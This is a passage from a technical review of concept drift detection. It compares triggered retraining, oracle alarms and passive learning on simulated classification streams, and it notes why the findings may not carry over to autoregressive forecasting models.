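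*Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) tests how much a perfect detector would help. It compares real detectors with an oracle that raises the alarm at the right moment, and with a passive classifier that keeps learning and never resets. The experiment used 500 simulated streams of each type, each with 1,000 observations and one sudden drift near the middle.

Detection clearly helped on the Sine streams. On another type, the passive classifier did about as well as the one with perfect alarms, and real detectors gave higher error rates even when they caught the drift. On a third type, decision trees and logistic regression gained slightly from detection, while a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar past observations, did worse with it. Repeated resets did more harm when the drift was mild, which is consistent with the window calculations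 for small jumps.

These streams contain only sudden drifts, which should favour triggers, so triggers might do even worse under gradual drift. *The Window Dilemma* used real streams of 1,600 to 581,012 records but ran every method at its default settings, so better-tuned detectors might have done better. Both studies concern classification, as do Regol and colleagues' experiments comparing triggers with schedules. For sales forecasts, Zanotti suggested retraining only when errors exceed a threshold, but did not test this.

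Results for classifiers retrained from scratch may not carry over to forecasting models that take recent values as inputs. Suppose a frozen model forecasts the old mean plus 0.9 times the last value's deviation from that mean. After the level jumps by δ, the new inputs bring most of the jump into the forecast, so the lasting bias is only 0.1δ, compared with δ for a model that always forecasts the old mean. Triggered retraining therefore has much less error to remove.
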